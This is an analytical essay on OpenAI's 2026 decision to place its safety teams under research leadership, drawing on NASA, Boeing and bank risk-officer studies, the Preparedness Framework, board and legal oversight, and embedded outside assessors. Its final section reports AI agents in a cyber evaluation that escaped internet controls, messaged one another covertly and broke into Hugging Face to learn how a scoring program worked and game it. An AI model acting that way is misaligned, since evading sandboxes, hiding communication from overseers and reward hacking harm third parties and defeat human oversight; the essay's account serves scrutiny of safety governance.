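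A merged safety team can find more faults than a separate one and still get fewer of them to the chief executive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 100 serious faults. A separate team finds 60 and reports them all directly to the chief executive. A merged team has better access and finds 80, but its reports pass through two managers. If each manager passes on 80% of them at full strength, the chief executive hears of 64% of the 80, or about 51 faults. To match the separate team, each manager would have to pass on about 87%.

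That calculation assumes that every fault needs the chief executive's attention. Suppose instead that the merged team finds half of its 80 faults early enough to repair them without delaying the launch. Managers have little reason to suppress those 40, so the company repairs them. The chief executive hears about 64% of the other 40, or roughly 26. The company has then repaired or properly considered 66 faults, compared with 60 under the separate team.

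Chen's promise to involve safety staff earlier is therefore the most important part of his case. The merger could make OpenAI's models safer, even though it weakens the team's independence, if safety staff find more faults while they are still easy to fix. If they mostly keep testing nearly finished models, OpenAI will have given up some of the team's independence for very little benefit.

A company could also try to get both benefits by keeping the people who make training safer inside research and having the people who judge the finished model report to someone else. The judges would still need early access and their own compute, and they would lose some of the everyday contact that the spokesperson's argument depends on. But the company would keep a separate reporting line for faults found late, where it helps most. OpenAI's July arrangement puts both kinds of work under Glaese.

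### Glaese's background

Glaese was head of alignment before her promotion, so OpenAI's safety teams report to someone with experience in safety research. She probably understands a worrying test result better than most research executives, and may take it more seriously. In the invented case, a vice president with her background might well have asked for the delay. It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's other research she runs, since Chen remains in charge of research as a whole. If she runs little beyond alignment and safety, Chen is the executive most clearly responsible for both making research progress and judging its safety.

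Her background, however, creates its own conflict. According to Kolter, the alignment team helps train models to "align with human values", while Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations. Alignment staff therefore help build the product that Safety Systems examines. When an evaluation shows that a new model misbehaves, the result partly reflects how well the alignment training worked. Glaese now oversees both the people who did that training and the people who evaluate the model. An alignment researcher may care deeply about the evaluation results and still be inclined to believe that her own team's method worked.

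Her qualifications also protect the safety teams only while she stays. Senior safety posts at OpenAI have changed hands often, and her successor could come from a part of research unconnected to safety. Jain, or whoever leads Safety Systems by then, would have the same reporting line but a much less sympathetic boss.

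## What have other industries learned about independent safety functions?

NASA, Boeing and large American banks have all had to decide whom their safety or risk staff should answer to, usually after a disaster. The inquiries into the space shuttle Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX led to calls to make technical staff independent of managers responsible for cost and schedule. Studies of banks give weaker and less consistent support for such independence. A separate reporting line seems to have helped little where safety staff lacked money, information or the power to refuse.

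### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing the debris wanted pictures of the damage, but shuttle managers decided they didn't need any. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The safety staff, who were supposed to check the managers' judgement, did not speak up.

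After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a commission recommended that NASA create a safety office whose head would report directly to the administrator and have direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA opened the office that July but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors objected that NASA's field safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were meant to oversee, and NASA had still not changed this by 2003.

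For almost 17 years, NASA's head of safety had the kind of direct access to top leadership that Johannes Heidecke probably lost in March 2026. That access made little difference because the shuttle programme controlled almost everything else. The programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, and its budget determined how much it could buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters in safety decisions, and he was expected to assess his own work independently before each launch.

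NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, and the International Space Station's construction schedule added pressure to fly. The board thought such pressure could easily influence safety discussions without anyone intending it. Safety staff could either approve the engineers' analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information and better means of analysing it.

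The board therefore called for a technical authority that would set the shuttle's requirements and control every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Spaceflight Now quotes the board as saying this authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule and program cost". The board also wanted the safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety programmes. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick's publication that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

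The board took its models from organisations with good records. Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident involving a reactor. The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies Air Force launches, which failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations partly because they had succeeded, so the comparison can't show how often the same structure fails. Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

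Naval Reactors also builds safety into engineering. Its technical experts are responsible for safety themselves and don't leave it to a separate oversight office. They stay independent because other people manage the cost and schedule. The board found that built-in safety was also effective on the "shop floor" of NASA's shuttle programme, where workers prepared the hardware, but thought the programme needed independent people to judge the risks of the shuttle as a whole.

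Besides reporting lines, NASA and the Navy also differ in tenure. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. The five people who led Safety Systems or Preparedness at OpenAI up to July 2026 held the post for a median of about nine months.

### Boeing

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Some Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration while Boeing managers decided their pay. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, described in the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

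At the time, Boeing's engineers reported through separate business units, such as the one for commercial aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. A panel that Boeing set up after the crashes spent five months reviewing this and other practices. On its advice, the board recommended that all engineers report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. Boeing (2019) announced the recommendation that September, along with a proposal that employees acting for the FAA report to a new safety organisation.

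Boeing moved engineering and safety closer together, though people sometimes cite it as a company that separated safety from the people building the product. Boeing (2019) announced that Beth Pasztor, the vice president in charge of the new safety organisation, would report to both the chief engineer and a safety committee of the board. Her staff therefore answered to the head of the people who design the aircraft, much as OpenAI's safety teams answer to a research executive.

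The resemblance is limited, partly because Boeing's chief engineer did not run the business units that sold and delivered the aircraft. If OpenAI's research executives commit to launch dates, they are more like the heads of those units. If product executives set the dates and research mainly judges whether a model is ready, Mia Glaese and Mark Chen are closer to Boeing's chief engineer. Pasztor also had a second reporting line to the directors, so she could reach them without going through her manager.

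It is hard to tell how much the change helped. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022) records that the company moved 50,000 engineers into the new structure, but this shows only that it carried out the plan. An expert panel convened by the FAA reported in February 2024 that the restructuring had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against employees acting for the regulator. Managers could still do so through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The panel's finding fits the previous section's argument that a reporting line matters largely through pay and promotion.

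A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The fault arose in manufacturing, so the engineers' reporting line probably had little to do with it.

### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a head of safety's. The officer oversees traders and lenders who can earn large bonuses by taking risks that may not cause losses until years later. There are also enough banks for researchers to compare different structures statistically, which nobody can do with space agencies.

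In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid tested whether banks' share returns depended on whom the risk officer reported to. They compared information on 372 American banks at the end of 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. They could establish the reporting line at only 85 banks, most of them large. The risk officer reported to the board of directors at seven of these and to the chief executive at six.

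After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, the study found that share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Both results were statistically significant, and the pattern also held for return on equity, a measure of profit.

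The gap between the two arrangements is 52 points, twice the average loss of 26% among the 85 banks. A reporting line is unlikely to have caused a gap that large by itself. The estimate is based on 13 banks and a model with 16 explanatory variables, so a few unusual banks could have changed it greatly. It also measures what happened to shareholders, which is only loosely related to whether a bank was safe.

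In the same study, having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional meeting per year was associated with better ones. On the study's main estimates, a bank with a committee matched the returns of a bank without one at between six and seven meetings a year. The average committee met about four times a year.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six measures into an index of how strong each bank's risk management was:

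- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The index doesn't include whom risk officers report to, so the study is evidence for giving them standing, whoever their manager is. The study mainly looked at tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, enough to reduce an average fall of 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks with strong risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during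 it.

### Why the correlation may mislead

A cautious bank might avoid risky mortgages and also have its risk officer report to the board. Its shares would then hold up well in 2008 even if the risk officer had never changed a decision. Aebi and colleagues recorded each bank's structure before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the structure. But they acknowledged that they had no good way to rule out a hidden cause of both, such as caution.

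Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks that suffered the worst falls in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes its controls. They also compared each bank with itself over time and ran further statistical tests, which pointed to some effect of the controls themselves. They still thought it very difficult to separate that effect from the effect of the bank's attitude to risk.

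A law that forces companies to change makes a better test, because cautious companies aren't the only ones that adopt the structure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a study of the law's effects by Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues, who compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied and with similar banks just below the size threshold.

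The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found that bank risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the new officers or committees.

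This is the best evidence here on cause, but it covers a narrower question than the one about OpenAI: whether requiring banks to appoint a risk officer reduces risk, not whom that officer should report to. A bank that didn't want a risk officer could comply by hiring a weak one. All three studies could therefore be correct, because strong risk management may help at banks that want it even if forcing other banks to appoint a risk officer achieves little.

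Some risk officers may even have increased the risks their banks took. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Those with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest new derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. The sociologists argue that banks made risk managers executives to show compliance with new laws, and that these managers favoured the new derivatives because they already saw their job as getting the best return for the risk taken. The sociologists also suggest that other managers relaxed because somebody else was now in charge of risk.

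Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management, but interpreted this as a sensible response to danger. Canada's experience makes it harder to blame the job itself. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers but had far less trouble with derivatives, Kim Pernell told the University of Toronto. She wondered whether the Canadian officers had different aims or whether their chief executives and investors controlled them better.

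### The three lines of defence

Many banks and other companies divide this work using the three lines of defence model. The first line is the people whose work creates a risk and who have to manage it. The second line monitors them and sets limits. The third line, internal audit, checks whether both are doing their jobs and reports to the board. At a bank, a loan officer decides whether to lend to a property developer, the risk department limits the bank's total lending to developers, and auditors later check whether anyone enforced the limit.

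In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies. Researchers and product developers would form the first line, and risk and compliance specialists the second. He argued that assigning the roles explicitly could expose risks that nobody was covering and help directors oversee management.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett focused on the third line. He proposed a permanent team, independent of senior management, that would assess a developer's risk practices and report directly to its board. Such a team could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate view of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that it would cost money and add friction, that its value would depend on the people in it, and that there was little empirical evidence of its benefits.

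At OpenAI, the researchers who train a model belong to the first line, as do alignment staff when they help train it. Safety Systems acts as a second line when it tests the model and recommends safeguards. In 2025 the two lines shared no manager below the chief executive, Sam Altman, but since July 2026 alignment and Safety Systems have both reported to Glaese.

The merger doesn't necessarily violate the model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, revised the model in 2020 to say that companies may blend the first two lines, but it still insisted that internal audit be independent of management. By that standard, a company that merges safety with research needs auditors more, because everyone else who checks the work reports up through research.

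None of the safety teams OpenAI has dissolved did this kind of auditing. Such auditors would naturally report to its Safety and Security Committee, since that is a committee of the board, but part-time directors can't do the auditing themselves. An auditor could check whether evaluators got the chips they asked for, whether anyone softened their reports, and whether the head of safety's objections reached the chief executive. These checks wouldn't require the auditor to decide whether a particular model is safe.

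### What carries over to an AI lab

NASA's experience with funding applies most directly. A separate head of safety who had to ask the research team for chips would be in much the same position as NASA's safety office. Boeing's experience suggests also protecting evaluators' pay and promotion, whatever the reporting structure.

The lesson about access to information also applies to AI labs, and it supports OpenAI's case for integration. NASA's safety staff lost arguments partly because the engineers knew more than they did. A safety team that sees a model only shortly before launch would have the same problem. Naval Reactors and Boeing both put safety close to engineering, but kept engineering apart from the managers responsible for cost, schedule or sales. For a lab, that would mean letting safety staff work with researchers but having someone without a launch deadline judge the results.

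The banking figures don't apply to AI labs. Share returns in one financial crisis can't show how much a reporting line would change the risk from a model, and the Dodd-Frank study gives reason to doubt that a law requiring every lab to appoint a head of safety would achieve much by itself. The studies may still help outsiders interpret a company's choices. If cautious companies tend to choose strong and independent risk staff, a company's decision to weaken those staff could be a sign that its priorities are changing, even if the decision has little direct effect on risk.

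Comparisons with nuclear plants and airports, such as David Robinson's, are also limited because AI developers can specify so little in advance. Naval Reactors records the reason for every technical requirement, and the Navy's submarine programme rarely grants waivers. An independent authority can enforce rules like these because engineers largely agree on what a sound reactor or hull must withstand. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often a coding agent may misuse a password before it becomes too dangerous to release. A lab that copied NASA's proposed technical authority would first have to write requirements precise enough to test a model against.

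## Who can hold back a model at OpenAI?

OpenAI has testable written requirements for its models, but only for a few extreme dangers. These are in its Preparedness Framework, which also sets out how a model is approved for release. Staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee oversees that decision and can halt a release. The head of Safety Systems has no veto in this process, so the July merger did not remove one, but it did change who manages the staff whose tests the later reviewers rely on.

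### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, it was still the latest version in September 2026, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI had announced a revision in August 2026.

The framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three fields in which a model could contribute to such harm, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases a danger that already exists, and Critical when it could create a new kind of danger.

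| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems on its own, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
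| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model rated High in any field needs tighter security while OpenAI develops it. If the field is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

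At the Critical level, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under the framework, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap and judged that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The gap became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time. Because OpenAI writes the standard that would end a halt, it also decides how long the halt lasts.

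In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off its list of preparedness risks and moved it to other policies. It now studies nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous replication, but has no fixed thresholds for them. These changes probably explain why the company named nobody in charge of these areas when it described its preparedness work in August 2026.

### From the first test to the decision

Each model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. The testers use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. They send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group.

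The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI has done to prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

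OpenAI tells the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for any reviewer, but it means the group has to weigh the drawbacks of delay, which plenty of other people at the company already have reason to point out.

Every recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it. "Leadership" presumably means Sam Altman or someone he chooses. If he chose Mark Chen, the head of research, Chen would make management's final decision on a warning about his own department's model.

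OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The conditions make the exception narrower than Fortune's description suggests, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

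Many faults would never enter this process. The hypothetical coding agent that stole passwords in 1.5% of its trials falls far short of causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The advisory group might still hear of the thefts if the agent had reached High in cybersecurity, because the framework then calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment. Otherwise the argument over the launch date would stay among the managers, and who heard about it would depend largely on who reported to whom.

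### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI describes the group as a cross-functional body of its own leaders. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in 2025, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at the company, reportedly co-led it by August 2026. OpenAI's framework does not name the group's members.

These leaders have other jobs at OpenAI, where they report to managers. Some very likely report to research leadership, since the people who train models and the people who test them now both work under Chen. If Saachi Jain is a member, for example, she reviews reports from her own staff and advises a leadership that probably includes her manager's manager. Altman and his executives control the members' careers, whoever formally appoints them to the group.

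The group still has some useful powers. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a disaster could happen, and decides whether the framework applies in borderline cases. It can ask for independent expert opinions. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information.

That record has become more valuable since the merger. In the invented case, the head of safety's objection went no further than her vice president. That would be less likely if a committee's discussion of the problem were already on record. But the committee can discuss only the problems reported to it, and the people who presumably write the reports work for Jain, who works for Mia Glaese.

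### Pausing a training run

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave its teams a more immediate power over training and testing, but not over releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new automated monitoring of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The monitoring covers training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the company's Sol model.

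If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For release reviews, by contrast, the framework has no rule that disagreement among reviewers automatically stops a launch.

Research, safety and security share the decision on whether to hold back a model, and OpenAI has not explained what happens when they disagree about an alarm. Safety reports to research, so two of the three teams have the same boss.

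### The board's committee

Above management, the board's Safety and Security Committee has formal power to stop a release. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain goes through them clause by clause:

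- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models.
- It has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the corporation to reduce risks, including by halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's meetings.
- When they decide on safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

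None of the listed concessions covers who manages safety staff, so they don't forbid the July merger. The rule about the mission also seems to bind only directors, so it would affect a vice president weighing a launch date against a warning only if her decision reached the board.

OpenAI hasn't published the contract behind the approval right, so outsiders don't know how it defines "safety and security". The committee could have insisted on approving the merger itself if the definition is broad, but can rule only on particular models if it is narrow.

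The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter, its chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that, at other times, its requests for more data had held up a release. He said nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the power is real, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

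The committee's main weakness is that its members, who are part-time directors, depend on the company for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help oversee the corporation, although the corporation must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI undervalues the nonprofit's oversight. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may not have been thinking about the committee.

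The two boards are also almost identical, so most of the directors who are supposed to check the corporation also run it. The agreements required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, in September 2026. That makes two of the 11 directors, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, which says OpenAI did the bare minimum.

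### European and Californian law

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in Europe and California. The new policy covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. But Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the duty to stop development at Critical and applies mostly to models OpenAI has released. These omissions matter because OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks this policy. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

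The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule about the July merger. Companies that sign the code agree to define who is responsible for serious risks at every level of the organisation. Executives who run research or products should be responsible for the risks their work creates, and another executive should support and monitor how the company manages those risks. A company is presumed to have complied if it meets several conditions, including that the monitoring executive isn't also responsible for research or product development.

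Glaese, as vice president of research and safety, would not seem to meet that condition, and neither would Chen. But the code doesn't ban a joint post, because a company may show in another way that its responsibilities are clear. OpenAI could also give the monitoring role to someone outside research, such as its chief compliance officer.

OpenAI's document doesn't show which course the company took. In the section on responsibility, OpenAI promises "internal governance structures and practices" that meet the law. It makes one subsidiary responsible for compliance in the United States and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible in Europe, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. The document names no executive as the monitor. It lists the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Dylan Scandinaro lost that post two months after OpenAI published the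 document.

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission seems more likely to use these powers over a badly managed risk than over how a company is organised. In such a case, though, it could reasonably ask OpenAI who had been monitoring the research executives.

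California's law, SB 53, lets each company choose its own governance structure. Large developers must publish a framework that includes their "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. A company that put safety under research and said so in its framework would comply with that part of the law.

SB 53 may help safety staff more by protecting whistleblowers. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents, which should include many people in Safety Systems. Their employer must not retaliate if they tell the state's attorney general, or someone with authority inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must pass the reports to their directors every quarter. An evaluator therefore has a legally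 protected way to bypass her managers, but probably not for an ordinary fault like the stolen passwords.

Legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak up. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI's firings that autumn had exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI's reasons for the firings are disputed.

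### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally. Their staff would examine alignment and safeguards from inside the company.

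This is more than outsiders had before. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June remotely and under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Transluce has explained its new terms most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff are to work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessment.

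Apollo's project is larger, with six people working for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. According to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

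Goodfire's researchers will instead analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also mentioned a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make models safer, but it provides little independent judgement of them.

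If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

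The restriction matters because an assessor would need to hear from an evaluator who thinks a manager has softened her report. Even if she reaches Apollo, it can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Outside assessors have fairly strong publication rights. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and may say publicly if these affected its conclusions. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before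 assessors publish them.

None of the four has announced any power to stop a training run or a release. Before the pilots began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

Transluce has a direct route to people who can hold back a model. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or straight to the committee if necessary. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, including those about unreleased models. On the subjects it covers, the report would give Kolter and his colleagues an account of OpenAI's alignment tests without it first passing through Jain, Glaese or Chen. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up early that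 year with a more complete assessment, based on broader access.

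## What did the months after the merger show?

OpenAI repeatedly held back its models in the months after the merger, so safety concerns clearly carried weight with its leaders. The merger was probably not the main reason for this caution. OpenAI's models were breaking into another company's systems just as Heidecke's exit became public, and almost any management would have become more cautious after that. The evidence on independence is less favourable. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, and the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

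### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, to decide what safeguards they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

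Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Many copies of them, called agents, were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which joined the attack. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had already found a way to cheat on the test. They attacked mainly to learn how its scoring program worked, so that it would accept their answers. A coding model that rewrites its tests has much the same fault, but these agents did damage outside OpenAI.

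Some accounts date the breakout to May and others to July because they refer to different events. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's timeline. The 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | Safety probably moves under Mark Chen |
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
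| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using the messages, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and restarts the tests |
| 10 July | Wired reports Chen's memo and Heidecke's exit |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
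| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces the intrusion to its own agents and says so publicly |

### Failures that came before the merger

The merger can't have caused the missed warnings of May and June or the faults in training, where OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded the models for similar cheating.

OpenAI also had no automated monitors on these evaluations, though it ran them on many of its training runs. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising such behaviour.

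The tests restarted in the week of Chen's memo, so the reorganisation could have distracted people. But even an attentive manager would have had trouble spotting the agents without the monitors.

The March move is slightly more likely to be the cause, since the first missed warning came about two months after safety probably passed to Chen. But two months is a short time, and the weaknesses in the testing systems may have been older, so the incident is very weak evidence against putting safety under research.

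The episode reveals more about how warnings travelled inside OpenAI. In late May one team saw an agent using the messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about them and repaired the damaged service without understanding what the agents had been doing. This was a serious example of the "coordination challenges" that Chen complained of in the memo.

Whether the merger was the right remedy depends on who saw the messages, and OpenAI identifies them only as "an internal team". If they were researchers, working more closely with safety staff might have brought the warning to someone who recognised the danger. If they were safety staff, they already had the information, and the merger put another manager between them and the top of the company. The leaders who missed the warning were responsible for incident response, and security had reportedly moved under Greg Brockman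 in March, so joining safety to research may not have fixed that failure.

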